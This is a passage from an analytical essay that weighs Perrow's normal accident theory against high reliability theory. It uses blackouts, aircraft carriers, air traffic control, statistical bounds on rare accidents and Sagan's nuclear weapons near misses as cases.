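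Other researchers doubt that one smooth pattern covers all blackouts. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, point to models in which a failure either stops almost at once or takes down a large part of the grid, with little in between. They show that the outcome depends on the lines' spare capacity and the rules for how overloaded lines fail. The data also vary by grid and by how blackout size is measured. Carreras and colleagues acknowledged that their curve fitted power losses on the eastern grid poorly. In Europe, according to *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009), a power law described only 15 per cent of events when size was measured by the energy customers did not receive, and less than 10 per cent when it was measured by the power lost. In the western North American data, the tail included 102 of 185 events.

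The heavy tail is thus much better established than any explanation of it. Nobody has shown on a real grid that preventing small blackouts leads to larger ones. Hines and colleagues found that large blackouts did not become rarer over two decades, as the model would predict. But the same would be true if utilities had merely added capacity too slowly to keep up with demand.

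## Are these systems as complex and tightly coupled as the argument needs?

Perrow would expect very large blackouts if power grids are interactively complex and tightly coupled. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control have had few catastrophes for the amount of flying they handle, but this counts against his theory only if they also have both properties.

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) began their article on carriers with the prevailing view that most organizations doing complex, hazardous work under tight coupling "will fail spectacularly at some point". The argument that the three Berkeley cases refute this view has five steps:

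1. If normal accident theory is true, any system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have a serious system accident, however well people run it.
2. Carrier flight operations, air traffic control and the Californian grid are all interactively complex and tightly coupled.
3. Each has had so many chances to fail that, if the theory is true, it should have had such an accident by now.
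4. None of them has had one.
5. So the theory is probably false.

Most of the dispute is about step 2.

### Where Perrow put them on his chart

Perrow placed power grids near dams and railways, among the tightly coupled systems whose interactions are mostly linear. If he was right, step 2 is false for grids.

Perrow's view of air traffic control is less clear. In *Normal Accidents*, he wrote that better organization and "technological fixes" appeared to have made it both less complex and less tightly coupled. In his encyclopedia entry, he wrote that separation rules and narrow routes had loosened the coupling "somewhat". But his list of complex and tightly coupled systems at the start of that entry includes the air transport system, with its weather information, traffic control and airfields. Perhaps he thought that air transport as a whole was still complex and tightly coupled, but that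 traffic control had become less so. He doesn't say in the entry which of the two a test of the theory should examine.

Perrow also uses air traffic control as the example in his footnote about circular reasoning. He wrote that "there is no way to avoid this possible circularity", because his scheme grew out of studying many systems. He thought a proper test would need more rigorous concepts and systems that were not on the chart. This possible circularity makes air traffic control poor evidence for either side. If Perrow judged it to be fairly simple and loosely coupled because it had few accidents, then its few accidents cannot confirm his chart, and his defenders cannot use the chart to dismiss it as a counterexample.

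Aircraft carriers are the only one of the three systems that Perrow had not already classified by complexity and coupling, so they are the kind of test he asked for. But someone has to judge how complex and tightly coupled carriers are without relying on how often they have accidents.

### Loosely coupled by design

Leveson and colleagues reject step 2. They argue that air traffic control is safe because people designed it to be loosely coupled. Sectors affect one another only through controlled handoffs, and the spacing between aircraft gives controllers time to correct a mistake. Different kinds of flying also use separate airspace. On carriers, crews can delay or divert aircraft, particularly in peacetime, which is when the Berkeley group observed them. Dulac and colleagues call these systems relatively simple and write that their safety "seems to support Perrow's arguments rather than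 contradict them".

Leveson and colleagues also give a less flattering explanation of the sailor's power to stop flight operations. The sailor can only call off a landing, which is nearly always safe because the sky around a carrier is mostly empty, so the sailor doesn't need to understand the whole system. At a busy airport, the same decision can create a new danger. Leveson and colleagues cite recent near misses in which a pilot broke off a landing and came too close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Letting anyone stop the work is therefore a good rule only where stopping is safe, and a system where stopping is safe already has some slack.

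Some of their criticism of the chart as a whole is weaker. They object that the systems in its dangerous corner do not have the highest accident rates, since no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners crash very rarely, while mining, which Perrow considered fairly safe from system accidents, has always been dangerous. But Perrow was predicting system accidents, and most mining accidents are component failures in his terms. They also cite refineries and chemical plants as manufacturing with high accident rates, although Perrow's chart lists chemical plants separately, in the dangerous corner.

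They are more convincing when they say that a comparison of risks has to specify the hazard. A bakery and a refinery both transform materials, but only the refinery can poison a town. The choice of hazard also matters within a single system. A thunderstorm over Chicago soon delays flights across the country, so air traffic control is tightly coupled with respect to delays. Those delays help keep aircraft apart, so it is much more loosely coupled with respect to collisions.

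### How much the operators know

Critics have also cited the Berkeley group's own descriptions as evidence that the organizations it studied were not interactively complex. La Porte and Consolini wrote in 1991 that these organizations made decisions with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations", and that people there "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". They described the technical processes as relatively stable and well understood. Dulac and colleagues argue that this description excludes interactively complex systems by definition, because in such systems nobody can fully foresee or understand how the parts will affect one another.

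They contrast these organizations with the space shuttle program. Engineers had known for two decades that foam broke off the shuttle's external tank during launch, but they still did not fully understand why. The shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, including some that had backups. At any time, NASA had more than 3,000 waivers that allowed flights to continue despite possible problems that had not been resolved.

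The contrast is fair, but Dulac and colleagues overstate what La Porte and Consolini wrote by turning "nearly full" knowledge into "perfect knowledge". Perrow thought that unplanned interactions were few even in the most complex systems, so someone could know almost everything about such a system and still be surprised by one. In the same passage, La Porte and Consolini wrote that people feared "being lulled into supposing they have prepared for every contingency". Those people would have had little reason to fear this if their knowledge had been complete.

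For carriers, La Porte and Consolini's description may even overstate how well people understood the ship. The Navy's trouble with the ZOG computer system suggests that nobody fully understood how a carrier worked. "Nearly full knowledge" fits single tasks, such as setting the arresting gear, much better than it fits the whole ship.

The stability that La Porte and Consolini described also made interactions between parts of the system easier to anticipate. Leveson and colleagues count only a few major changes in about 75 years of carrier aviation, such as jet aircraft, the angled flight deck, the steam catapult and the mirror that guides pilots as they land. The Navy introduced improvements slowly, so crews had years to discover how each one interacted with everything else and to write rules against the combinations that had gone wrong. The next generation of sailors could then be trained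 to expect interactions that had surprised earlier crews.

### Judging the three cases

A defender of step 2 can reply that these operations are tightly coupled in time, whatever their structure. A jet low on fuel has to land soon, and a grid has to balance supply and demand continuously. The table applies Perrow's conditions for tight coupling.

| Condition | Carrier landings | Air traffic control | Power grid |
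|---|---|---|---|
| Can the process wait? | Yes, while fuel lasts | Yes on the ground; in the air, only by slowing or holding aircraft | No |
| Can people change the order of events? | They can change the order of aircraft, but not the steps of a landing | Yes, within limits | They can choose which power station to start, but not which line overloads next |
| Is there another way to do the job? | Landing ashore, if an airfield is in range | Other heights, routes, runways and airports | Other power stations, but operators cannot simply choose the path the power takes |
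| Is there slack? | Spare fuel and tanker aircraft, but little room on deck | The spacing between aircraft, which shrinks near airports | Reserve power stations and the line capacity that the N-1 criterion keeps free |
| Can people improvise? | Yes, until the last seconds | Often, with colleagues' help | Over minutes, but automatic devices have to deal with the first seconds |

**Carriers.** A carrier landing is loosely coupled until the aircraft is close to the deck, and then very tightly coupled for a few seconds. It is also extremely difficult, but difficulty is not the same as interactive complexity, as Perrow argued about building fighter planes. The landing is mostly linear because its steps come in a fixed order, everyone involved has rehearsed them, and any of them could predict the consequences of a wrong arresting-gear setting. So the Berkeley group's most impressive figure, the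 million arresting-gear settings on USS Enterprise, comes from a part of the ship's operations where Perrow would not have expected system accidents.

The crowded deck around the landing area does have one of the sources of complexity Perrow lists, which is proximity. In *Normal Accidents* he illustrates it with the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room and then the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. Nobody had designed a connection between the cargo and the engines, but one formed because they were so close.

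A flight deck packs fuel, bombs, hot exhaust and moving aircraft into a much smaller space, as anyone can see from a plan of the deck without knowing its accident record. The 1969 fire on USS Enterprise began with an unplanned connection among these hazards, and the 1967 fire on USS Forrestal showed how tight the coupling can be once bombs are involved. Combat also couples the rest of the ship more tightly to the deck and hangar, as when USS Harry S. Truman lost a jet while turning to avoid a missile.

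So the carrier's best-documented success comes from a mostly linear task, and its worst disasters came from the part of the ship that best fits Perrow's description. His theory predicts roughly this pattern. However, no deck disaster since the Nimitz crash of 1981 has been as deadly, even though decks have stayed crowded. The crews' skill may explain some of this improvement. The Navy's heat-resistant bombs may also explain some of it, because they take longer to explode in a fire, which loosens the coupling by giving firefighters more time to act.

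**Air traffic control.** Leveson and colleagues' description fits high-altitude flight well. Wide spacing and fixed handoffs make this part of the system fairly linear and loosely coupled.

It fits the area around a busy airport less well. At Reagan National, the airspace designers had separated traffic into routes but put two of them almost on top of each other, which left no time to correct a mistake. The barriers that failed together in the 2025 collision were also connected in a way nobody had planned. Some parts of air traffic control therefore come close to being both complex and tightly coupled. La Porte and Consolini's figure of about 375 million aircraft handlings does not distinguish these parts from the quiet stretches at high altitude.

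Power grids are the most tightly coupled of the three systems, because the generators on a grid are all physically connected. A sudden change in supply in Georgia can change the frequency measured in upstate New York. Operators loosen the coupling somewhat by replacing one power station's output with another's, but the Iberian blackout of 2025 developed too fast for them to do so.

Grids also have several features that Perrow associates with complexity. Many automatic controls act on the same lines, and operators infer much of what is happening from indirect measurements. The Iberian blackout involved a feedback loop between voltage and disconnections. Perrow's placement of grids on the linear side of his chart therefore looks wrong, or at least out of date. Since he drew it, electricity markets have divided control among more companies, and wind and solar plants have added many automatic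 controls.

The power grid is thus the strongest candidate for a system with both properties, but step 4 is least convincing there. The western grid, which includes California, had a blackout in August 1996, and the 2003 and 2025 blackouts were larger. Pacific Gas and Electric's operators may have been excellent in the 1980s, but their company ran only one part of a much larger grid.

In these three cases, the parts that come closest to being both complex and tightly coupled have the worst records. Three cases give Perrow only weak support. The reasoning may also be partly circular, as his is, because anyone judging these systems today already knows about the Forrestal fire and the great blackouts.

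### Accidents in which every part works

Leveson and colleagues think both sides of the debate confuse reliability with safety. In engineering, a component is reliable if it is likely to meet its specification for a given time under given conditions. Safety means freedom from unacceptable losses. A system can have either one without the other.

Their main example is the Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that its legs produced brief false signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal and expected. But the engineers who wrote the landing software thought such signals meant the craft had landed, so their program shut off the engines while it was still in the air. The legs, the software and the engines all worked as specified, but the designers had failed to consider how the legs and the software would affect each other.

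Decisions can combine in the same way. The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. Leveson and colleagues cite the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who traced the accident to separate decisions about the ship, the harbor, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. The people making each decision could not see how it would interact with the others.

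Air traffic control and power grids have had similar accidents. TCAS at Überlingen, the relay on the Sammis-Star line and Spain's automatic load shedding all worked as designed.

These events are also a problem for Perrow, because he defines an accident as a failure that damages part of a system and disrupts its output. His emphasis on unplanned interactions is still useful, but those interactions can begin without anything breaking.

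Leveson and colleagues point out that redundancy protects best against random, individual failures in loosely coupled systems, and they think the high-reliability researchers saw it succeed under those conditions. The arresting gear fits this description. A second person can catch a colleague's wrong number, but cannot catch a design that causes harm even when everyone follows it correctly. Thousands of successful checks are therefore weak counterexamples to Perrow's theory, because they provide little evidence about the accidents that concern him most.

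Reliability and safety can also conflict. The Navy could make carrier landings safer by allowing them only in perfect weather and only by its most experienced pilots, but it would then train far fewer people for war. Grid operators similarly give up some service for safety when they order rolling blackouts. The Berkeley group admired the organizations it studied for being both reliable and safe. That is an accomplishment, but Perrow's theory is about accidents, so a record of uninterrupted service does not test it.

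### What the words mean

Much of the disagreement over step 2 arises because its terms are vague. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that Perrow's concepts are so poorly defined that it is unclear which accidents the theory covers. He also thought the theory applied to only a very small category of accidents and was wrong in some crucial respects.

Carriers show how hard it is to apply Perrow's definitions. An analyst can call a landing tightly coupled because the aircraft has two or three seconds to stop, or loosely coupled because the crew could have sent it around again half a minute earlier. Perrow's checklist supports both answers, and it has no rule for weighing its conditions or for choosing how much of the operation to examine. Perrow wrote in *Normal Accidents* that, strictly speaking, only interactions are linear or complex, not systems.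 If so, labeling a whole carrier or a whole national airspace was always likely to lead to disagreements like this one.

Leveson and colleagues make a similar complaint and suggest more precise terms. Engineers distinguish several kinds of complexity, and they separate coupling in time from coupling through control, data or physical structure. Two aircraft in neighboring sectors may be coupled in time, because both will reach the same airport at six o'clock, but have no structural coupling through which a fault in one could damage the other. Many of the opposing claims about air traffic control become compatible once each side specifies which kind of coupling it means.

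Hopkins also objected to later attempts to widen the theory. Scott Sagan, for example, had added the limits of people's reasoning and the competing interests of groups within an organization, which help to explain why organizations fail to learn from accidents. Hopkins thought such additions replaced Perrow's theory with a different one. If competing interests and poor learning cause accidents, they could do so in a simple system too, and it would matter much less whether a carrier is complex or tightly coupled.

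### Can a well-run system ever refute the theory?

Even if Leveson and colleagues are right that air traffic control is loosely coupled, a defender of the Berkeley group can answer that it did not start out that way, and that loosening it was itself the achievement of a highly reliable organization. In the 1930s, controllers tracked flights with maps, blackboards and boat-shaped weights. They had no direct radio link to the aircraft and telephoned one another to coordinate. Aircraft have not become slower since then and traffic has not thinned, but people have invented sectors and radar spacing, and controllers still have to maintain that spacing for every flight. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, a later collection of work on highly reliable organizations, all the organizations in the original project took many years to reach the performance that the researchers observed.

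This reply creates a problem for Perrow's theory. Hundreds of fast aircraft sharing the same sky are tightly coupled if coupling is judged without any management, and a good safety record then counts against the theory. If an analyst instead judges coupling after the controllers have done their work, the record is what the theory predicts, but every organization that manages its hazards well will also count as loosely coupled. A defender of the theory could then blame any accident on coupling that was too tight and credit any success to coupling that was loose enough, so no well-run system could refute it.

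According to *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), a reply to one of his commentaries, Perrow maintained that normal accidents are inevitable whether or not an organization follows high-reliability practices. So he did not think that vigilance and good training were enough to move a system out of the complex, tightly coupled category. But he did think redesign could help. In *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (1999), he proposed dividing such systems into units connected by monitored links, even though this makes them less efficient. Air traffic sectors with handoffs between them match this proposal closely.

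An analyst can therefore count a change as reducing complexity or coupling only if it alters the system's structure and would remain if the staff became careless. Fixed sectors and heat-resistant bombs meet this test, but a colleague coming over to watch a busy controller's display and a crew listening carefully for wrong numbers do not. This rule makes the theory testable. It would count against the theory if a system stayed complex and tightly coupled in its structure but avoided system accidents for a very long time through the skill of its staff.

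Some changes are hard to classify. The five-mile minimum is a permanent rule, but it creates space between aircraft only when controllers enforce it. Experience is also hard to classify. *Reconciliation can lead to better application* also reports Perrow's view that complexity and coupling do not depend on the time of operation. If he meant how long a system has been running, this does not fit well with his book, where he counts unfamiliar interactions as complex. People become familiar with a system by working in it for years, as carrier crews have.

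Even so, the rule is clear enough to show that the three original cases can prove little. Much of the safety of air traffic control comes from its structure, so that case mostly illustrates Perrow's advice. The strongest evidence from carriers comes from a linear task, and power grids have had the large failures that they should not have had if the argument were right.

Diablo Canyon, the nuclear plant that the Berkeley group added later, is a better candidate. Perrow put nuclear plants firmly among the complex and tightly coupled systems, and the careful negotiation that Paul Schulman observed there was part of how people worked, not of the reactors' design. The plant has run for about forty years without an accident like Three Mile Island. But it has only two reactors, and most other American nuclear plants have also avoided such an accident.

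## How much does a record of few accidents prove?

Diablo Canyon's two reactors have run for about eighty reactor-years in total without a serious accident. That record means little unless we know how many accidents to expect over that time, and normal accident theory gives no rate. The third step of the argument from the three Berkeley cases has the same gap, because nobody has established how many chances to fail a system must have before a lack of accidents counts against the theory.

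In 1990 Karlene Roberts proposed a numerical test of reliability, which an organization passes if it has avoided tens of thousands of possible catastrophes. Dulac and colleagues say that every second could count as a chance to fail. Even a factory that blew up every evening would then pass, because a day has 86,400 seconds. They add that most societies would immediately close an organization with a worse record than that, so almost every organization still operating would pass.

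Roberts presumably had more sensible units in mind, such as carrier landings, but her test still counts successes and ignores failures. A ship with 50,000 safe landings would pass whether it had five disasters or none. Dulac and colleagues say carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other high-risk activities, though they give no figures.

### The rule of three

If every trial has the same small probability p of ending in disaster, and the trials are independent, then n trials without a disaster put a 95 per cent upper bound on p of about 3/n. The probability of getting through n trials without a disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) and falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. If p were higher than 3/n, a record this clean would occur less than about one time in twenty.

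On USS Carl Vinson, nobody could remember a reportable incident in the first 70,000 landings. If there were none, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is 3/70,000, or about 4 in 100,000 landings. A carrier makes up to 10,000 landings in a deployment, and at that rate about one in three deployments of that size would include at least one incident.

The Vinson's record also doesn't show that its crew was better than average. The Navy veterans' recollections implied about one serious arresting-gear error in 400,000 landings across the whole fleet. A ship with that error rate would have about an 84 per cent chance of completing 70,000 landings without one. The researchers also relied on people's memories, which are weaker evidence than a written record. The ship replaces almost its entire crew every forty months, so few of the people they asked can have been aboard for the earliest landings.

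The air traffic control record covers many more operations. La Porte and Consolini's five years included about 375 million aircraft handlings, with no midair collision between two aircraft under positive control. The upper bound on the collision rate is 3/375,000,000, or 8 per billion handlings. At 75 million handlings a year, that is 0.6 collisions a year, so the record cannot rule out an average of one such collision every twenty months. Five years without a collision gives the same limit, whatever the number of handlings.

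The bound looks very different depending on what the analyst counts as a trial.

| What counts as one trial | Trials without a collision | 95% upper bound on the risk per trial |
|---|---|---|
| One aircraft handling | 375 million | 8 in a billion |
| One flight, if each involves five handlings | 75 million | 4 in 100 million |
| One year | 5 | 45 in 100 |
| One handling in crowded airspace, if these are 1 per cent of the total | 3.75 million | 8 in 10 million |

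(With only five trials, 3/n is too rough, so the figure for one year comes from the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).)

The bounds for handlings, flights and years all describe the same risk in different units, and anyone who wants the record to sound impressive will choose handlings. The bound for crowded airspace, however, depends on a judgment about where the danger lies. If nearly all the risk comes from places like the approach to Reagan National, the hundreds of millions of quiet handlings at high altitude are hardly evidence, and the bound for the dangerous handlings is a hundred times weaker.

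Assuming that landings are independent also makes the record look stronger than it is. Landings on one ship share a crew, a maintenance department and often the same weather, so 70,000 of them provide less evidence than 70,000 unconnected trials would. They also provide little evidence about conditions that the sample hardly included. The Berkeley group studied carriers in peacetime, and USS Harry S. Truman lost three jets in a single wartime deployment.

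### Disasters too rare to count

The accidents that matter most to Perrow's argument may happen less than once in the working life of any organization a researcher could study. A fleet of twelve carriers, roughly the size of the American one, accumulates 480 carrier-years in forty years. The table lists the probability that such a fleet has no disaster in that time, for several true disaster rates.

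| True rate of disasters | Chance of none in 480 carrier-years |
|---|---|
| One per 100 carrier-years | 0.8% |
| One per 500 carrier-years | 38% |
| One per 1,000 carrier-years | 62% |
| One per 10,000 carrier-years | 95% |

If the disaster rate is one per 1,000 carrier-years, the fleet has a better than even chance of going forty years without a disaster. That record would be only about one and a half times as likely if the rate were one per 10,000. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would end up 61 per cent confident in the lower one. Ruling out the higher rate at the usual 95 per cent level would take 3,000 carrier-years without a disaster, or 250 years for this fleet.

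The record is still good evidence that carriers became much safer after the deadly flight-deck fires of 1967 to 1981. There were three of these disasters, or one every five years, and no flight-deck accident has killed as many people since. If disasters had continued at that rate, the chance of 45 years without one would be about one in 8,000. This exaggerates the case a little, because the period starts with one disaster and ends with another, and the size of the fleet has changed. The record is too short to show with much confidence whether the remaining risk is one disaster in 500 carrier-years or one in 5,000, and Perrow and the high reliability theorists could both accept either figure.

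Small accidents are common enough to count, but their frequency can be a misleading guide to the risk of rare disasters. Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, describe how many industries cut minor incidents and injuries until the figures stopped improving, and how some of them then had large fatal accidents that surprised them. If large accidents have different causes from small ones, a company can prevent most sprained ankles without making an explosion any less likely. Power grids have a similar problem because blackout sizes have a heavy tail, so one very large blackout can outweigh years of small ones.

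Near misses are closer to the events that matter. Bennett's chapter on the risk of nuclear weapons use argues that investigators have made airline travel and anesthesia much safer because both produce enough accidents and near misses to study, and that nuclear war is perhaps the hardest disaster to assess. But to estimate the risk of disaster from a count of near misses, an analyst also has to know what fraction of them end in disaster. Radar tracks around Reagan National showed 348 encounters within 500 feet over about seven years, and there was one collision. With only one collision, the fraction could be anything from about one in 60 to one in 14,000. That range probably overstates the danger, because investigators counted the encounters at this airport only after the collision.

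### Choosing only the successes

The Berkeley group chose its organizations because it had already judged them reliable. This was a reasonable way to start, since the group wanted to describe how such organizations work, but it becomes a problem when anyone uses the descriptions to explain why the organizations are reliable.

If 1,000 chemical companies were equally careful and equally dangerous, each with a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe every year, about 360 of them would have no catastrophe in twenty years, purely by luck. A researcher who visited three of the lucky ones would find thorough training, several layers of checking and employees who worry about accidents. The other 640 would have trained and checked in the same way, but the researcher could not discover this without visiting some of them.

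A proper comparison needs organizations with and without the practices, including some in each category that had accidents and some that did not. The original study looked only at organizations that had both the practices and good records. NASA, which runs hazardous technology under intense public scrutiny and has lost two space shuttles, might have provided a useful contrast, but Bourrier notes that the researchers never considered it a high-reliability organization.

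Bourrier defends the original choice by pointing out that the group did not define these organizations by their accident records alone. Society's demand that they operate without failure set them apart. On this definition, an organization could have a disaster and still count as a high-reliability organization. This removes the circularity of calling an organization reliable because it has not failed yet, but it also means that we cannot tell from the label whether the organization is safe.

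Gene Rochlin wrote in 1993 that the label "high reliability" wrongly implied an absolute and fixed standard, when the group was judging how well people managed a demanding technology in an unforgiving environment. He thought "reliability-seeking" might have been a better term. An organization can seek reliability and fail to achieve it, so this term would have made the missing comparison more obvious.

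Researchers in health care have since tried something closer to a proper comparison, because hospital patients are harmed often enough to count. Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, surveyed children's hospitals in an American safety network about how far they had adopted high-reliability practices, and compared the answers with an index of serious harm to patients. The overall score had no clear association with harm (odds ratio 0.91, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.78 to 1.05). Neither did the leadership score, but hospitals that scored higher on safety culture had less harm (odds ratio 0.63, interval 0.42 to 0.95).

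This is modest evidence. Only 25 of the 95 invited organizations made it into the final results, and when researchers test several scores separately, one may look important by chance. *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, a review of eight such studies, also reports a more favorable one by Lyren and colleagues. They associated high-reliability principles with a 71 per cent reduction in several kinds of harm that patients acquire in hospital, and a 32 per cent reduction in serious safety events. The disagreement between the studies shows that researchers can test the claim and find it unsupported. But falls, infections and medication errors are mostly component failures in Perrow's terms, and he never denied that good organization could make those rarer.

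### Sagan's test: American nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan set out to test normal accident theory and high reliability theory on the American nuclear arsenal, where the record of catastrophes is no help in choosing between them. No nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident and nobody has started a nuclear war by mistake, which seems to support high reliability theory. But nuclear weapons had existed for less than fifty years when he wrote, and an accidental nuclear war would settle the question only if someone survived to record it.

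He therefore asked what each theory implies about everyday behavior inside an organization, which leaves evidence whether or not a disaster follows. Neither theory came as a neat list of predictions, so he assembled one for each from the writings of its supporters. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on this literature, sets out the conditions that he attributed to the optimists. His comparison looks roughly like this:

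| | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Goals** | Leaders put safety first and everyone knows it | Safety competes with other goals |
| **Redundancy** | Backups make a reliable system out of unreliable parts | Backups add complexity, hide faults and encourage people to take risks |
| **Authority** | People close to a problem can act quickly, and a shared culture keeps their decisions consistent | A complex, tightly coupled system needs central and local control at once, and cannot have both |
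| **Training** | Constant operations and exercises keep people ready | Nobody can rehearse an event that nobody has imagined |
| **Learning** | Organizations learn from accidents, near misses and simulations | Fear of blame, secrecy and faulty reports get in the way of learning |

Sagan chose nuclear weapons because they should be an easy case for high reliability theory and a hard one for Perrow's. The military had enormous budgets, strict discipline and control over its members' lives, and everyone involved had a very strong reason to avoid an accident. If any organization could overcome complexity and tight coupling, the military should. Evidence of the problems Perrow described would therefore count for more there than in a badly run chemical plant.

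He then searched interviews, official histories and newly declassified archives. Much of what he found came from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when American forces were on high alert.

On the night of 25 October, a guard at an air defense center in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which was connected to alarms at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault caused the wrong alarm to ring, the signal for fighter pilots to take off. Their aircraft carried nuclear weapons, and the pilots believed that a war had started. An officer drove onto the runway and signaled to them to stop. Nobody had planned for a connection between a fence in Minnesota and nuclear-armed fighters in Wisconsin, which makes this a good example of interactive complexity.

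During the Cuban missile crisis, crews at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California were fitting nuclear warheads to missiles. One Atlas missile there was waiting for a routine test, and at four in the morning on 26 October 1962 a crew launched it over the Pacific as planned. Michael Krepon recounts in *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) that leaders in Washington were watching the missiles in Cuba closely and did not know about the launch. He adds that Moscow fortunately had no early-warning satellite in orbit to see it. Everyone at Vandenberg seems to have followed the schedule correctly, but the combination of two programs that were each reasonable alone created the danger.

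On the morning of 28 October, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a missile attack from Cuba. A test tape simulating a launch from Cuba was running when a satellite appeared over the horizon. The operators mistook the two for a real missile and predicted that it would hit Florida within minutes. Other radars that should have been able to check the report were not operating. The operators found their mistake after the predicted time passed without an explosion. Aspects of History's *Nuclear Near Misses* also describes the event.

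Sagan also examined a later accident at Thule, in Greenland, where the United States had a large radar for detecting Soviet missiles. A bomber kept watch on the base from the air so that, if contact with Thule broke off, its crew could report whether the base was still there. In January 1968 the bomber on watch caught fire and crashed on the ice a few miles from the base with four nuclear bombs aboard. The bombs' conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* reports that the next day the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air.

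The bomber was a backup, and Sagan saw in it a danger that he later described more generally in his work on redundancy. If it had crashed into the base, or one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, commanders in the United States would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same time. This would have looked to them much like a Soviet attack, but the cause would have been the aircraft that was there to prevent such a misunderstanding.

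Sagan concluded that the evidence supported normal accident theory much more than high reliability theory. Backups had interacted in unexpected ways, and people had often reported incidents in a way that protected their units. Lessons from earlier incidents also got lost. In November 1979 a test program put a simulated Soviet attack onto live warning screens, as the test tape at Moorestown had done seventeen years earlier. He gave much of the credit for avoiding catastrophe to luck, and to people who used common sense when the system gave them misleading information.

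### Luck or robustness?

Leveson and colleagues admire Sagan's collection of near misses but think a pessimist could read it as a list of narrow escapes, while an optimist could reply that dozens of things went wrong in the most dangerous weeks of the Cold War and the defenses held every time. They found no systematic method in the literature for deciding between these readings.

The four sequences stopped for different reasons. At Volk Field, an officer on the spot acted without waiting for orders, as the high reliability theorists would have hoped. The sequence at Moorestown stopped mostly because of the decision to wait and the short time before the predicted impact. At Thule, the bombs' designers deserve some credit for the lack of a nuclear explosion, but nobody had planned for the aircraft to miss the base. At Vandenberg, no American safeguard stopped the sequence, and safety depended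 on what the Soviet Union could not see. So Volk Field and perhaps part of Moorestown support the optimists, but the escapes at Vandenberg and Thule depended heavily on things the organization did not control.

Sagan's method has its own selection problem, the reverse of the Berkeley group's. He looked for things that had gone wrong, which an archive will always contain, and he could not count all the alarms that people had handled correctly. Around the time of the crisis, American bombers on airborne alert flew about 20 million miles without a reported accident, which a study of near misses can easily overlook. That record did not guarantee much about the future, since bombers on the same kind of alert crashed in Spain in 1966 and at Thule in 1968. Sagan's near misses prove that there were several routes to an accidental war, but we can't tell from them how likely each one was.

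His choice of case also limits what he can show about aircraft carriers or air traffic control. Nuclear forces may have the money and discipline that high reliability theory calls for, but they cannot practice a real nuclear war, and in October 1962 they were doing many things they had never done before. A carrier crew lands aircraft all day and finds out within seconds whether it has made a mistake. An advocate of high reliability theory could accept everything in the book and conclude that organizations need frequent, realistic feedback.

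### The 1994 exchange

The *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* devoted a symposium to Sagan's book in 1994. In the opening article, "A Strawman Speaks Up", Todd La Porte complained that Sagan had put together an optimistic theory that the Berkeley group did not hold, and had then argued against it. He said the group had only tried to describe how some unusual organizations worked.

La Porte was partly right about learning. Sagan's version of high reliability theory combined the Berkeley studies with work by others, including the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought trial and error was the best way to manage risk. Bourrier notes that the Berkeley group was reluctant to follow Wildavsky because it was studying organizations where trial and error would be too dangerous. When Sagan showed that the military had learned badly from its mistakes, he was therefore partly refuting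 Wildavsky rather than the Berkeley group.

The rest of Sagan's summary is harder to call a strawman. In a passage that *High reliability organizations* quotes, he said the theorists share the belief that organizations, "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties". He did not accuse them of believing that people are perfectly rational. His description fairly matches what the Berkeley group reported from the flight deck, where a dozen people listen in case one person gives a wrong number.

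Perrow welcomed the book in his response, *The Limits of Safety: The Enhancement of a Theory of Accidents* (reprinted in 2006). He rejected any kinship with the Berkeley work, but the two theories had some common ground. Bourrier cites his article for the point that both had emphasized organizations in a field that engineers had dominated.

La Porte and Rochlin then wrote a joint rejoinder to Perrow, disputing his account of their work. Sagan ended the exchange with "Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability", which turned to conflicts of interest within organizations. A commander may want a safe base and also want his superiors to think that it already is one. If so, he has a reason to keep a near miss out of his reports, and training will not remove that reason. The idea is one of the additions that Andrew Hopkins thought replaced Perrow's theory, but it explains why an organization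 might fail to learn even from an accident that everybody understands, which complexity and coupling do not explain.

If, as La Porte argued, the Berkeley group only described how certain organizations worked and did not claim that such organizations can prevent accidents indefinitely, then Sagan's near misses do not refute the group's work, but the organizations' clean records do not refute Perrow either. People who cite aircraft carriers as proof that normal accident theory is wrong need the stronger claim, which La Porte called a strawman.

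### Could either theory turn out to be wrong?

Supporters of both theories often use them in ways that can explain any outcome. If a complex and tightly coupled system has an accident, Perrow's supporters can say that it was inevitable, and if it has none, they can say that it has not run for long enough. If a well-regarded organization has an accident, high reliability theorists can say that it had stopped being highly reliable. They might be right in a particular case, but if they decide this only after the accident, they have not predicted anything.

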